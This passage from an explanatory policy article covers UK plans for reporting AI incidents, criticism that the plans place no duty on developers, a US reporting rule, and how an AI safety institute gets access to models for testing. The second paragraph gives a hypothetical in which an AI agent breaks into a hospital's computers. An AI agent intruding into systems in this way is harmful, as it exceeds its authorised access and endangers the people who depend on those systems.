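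Narayan's speech of 12 October did not change this. He appealed to companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, but he announced no penalty for those that did. He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to consider amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The amendments could cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

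Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had criticised the speech for placing no obligation on AI developers, also pointed out that ministers had only promised to "consider", "explore" or "look at" these measures. She noted that a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as power or water companies. Under such a rule, a hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its computers, but the company that built the agent might not have to.

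The United States had moved faster on this point. Three days before Narayan spoke, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. British officials might learn of some incidents from these reports, but only if the Americans shared them.

Even a strict version of the British amendments would not guarantee the institute access to models, because the amendments cover reporting, not testing. Parliament could go further and give the institute a right to test models by requiring companies to submit them before selling them in Britain. A company under pressure from the White House could still launch in America first, or not launch in Britain at all.

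Until Parliament acts, the institute depends on being useful to the companies, and money helps with that. Skilled testers find faults that a developer would want to fix before release. Better protection against theft also matters, because Sequent's founders expect AI companies to withhold their most advanced models from outside organisations with weak security. Some of the £120 million could pay for both, but neither would have satisfied an American government that wanted to test the models first.
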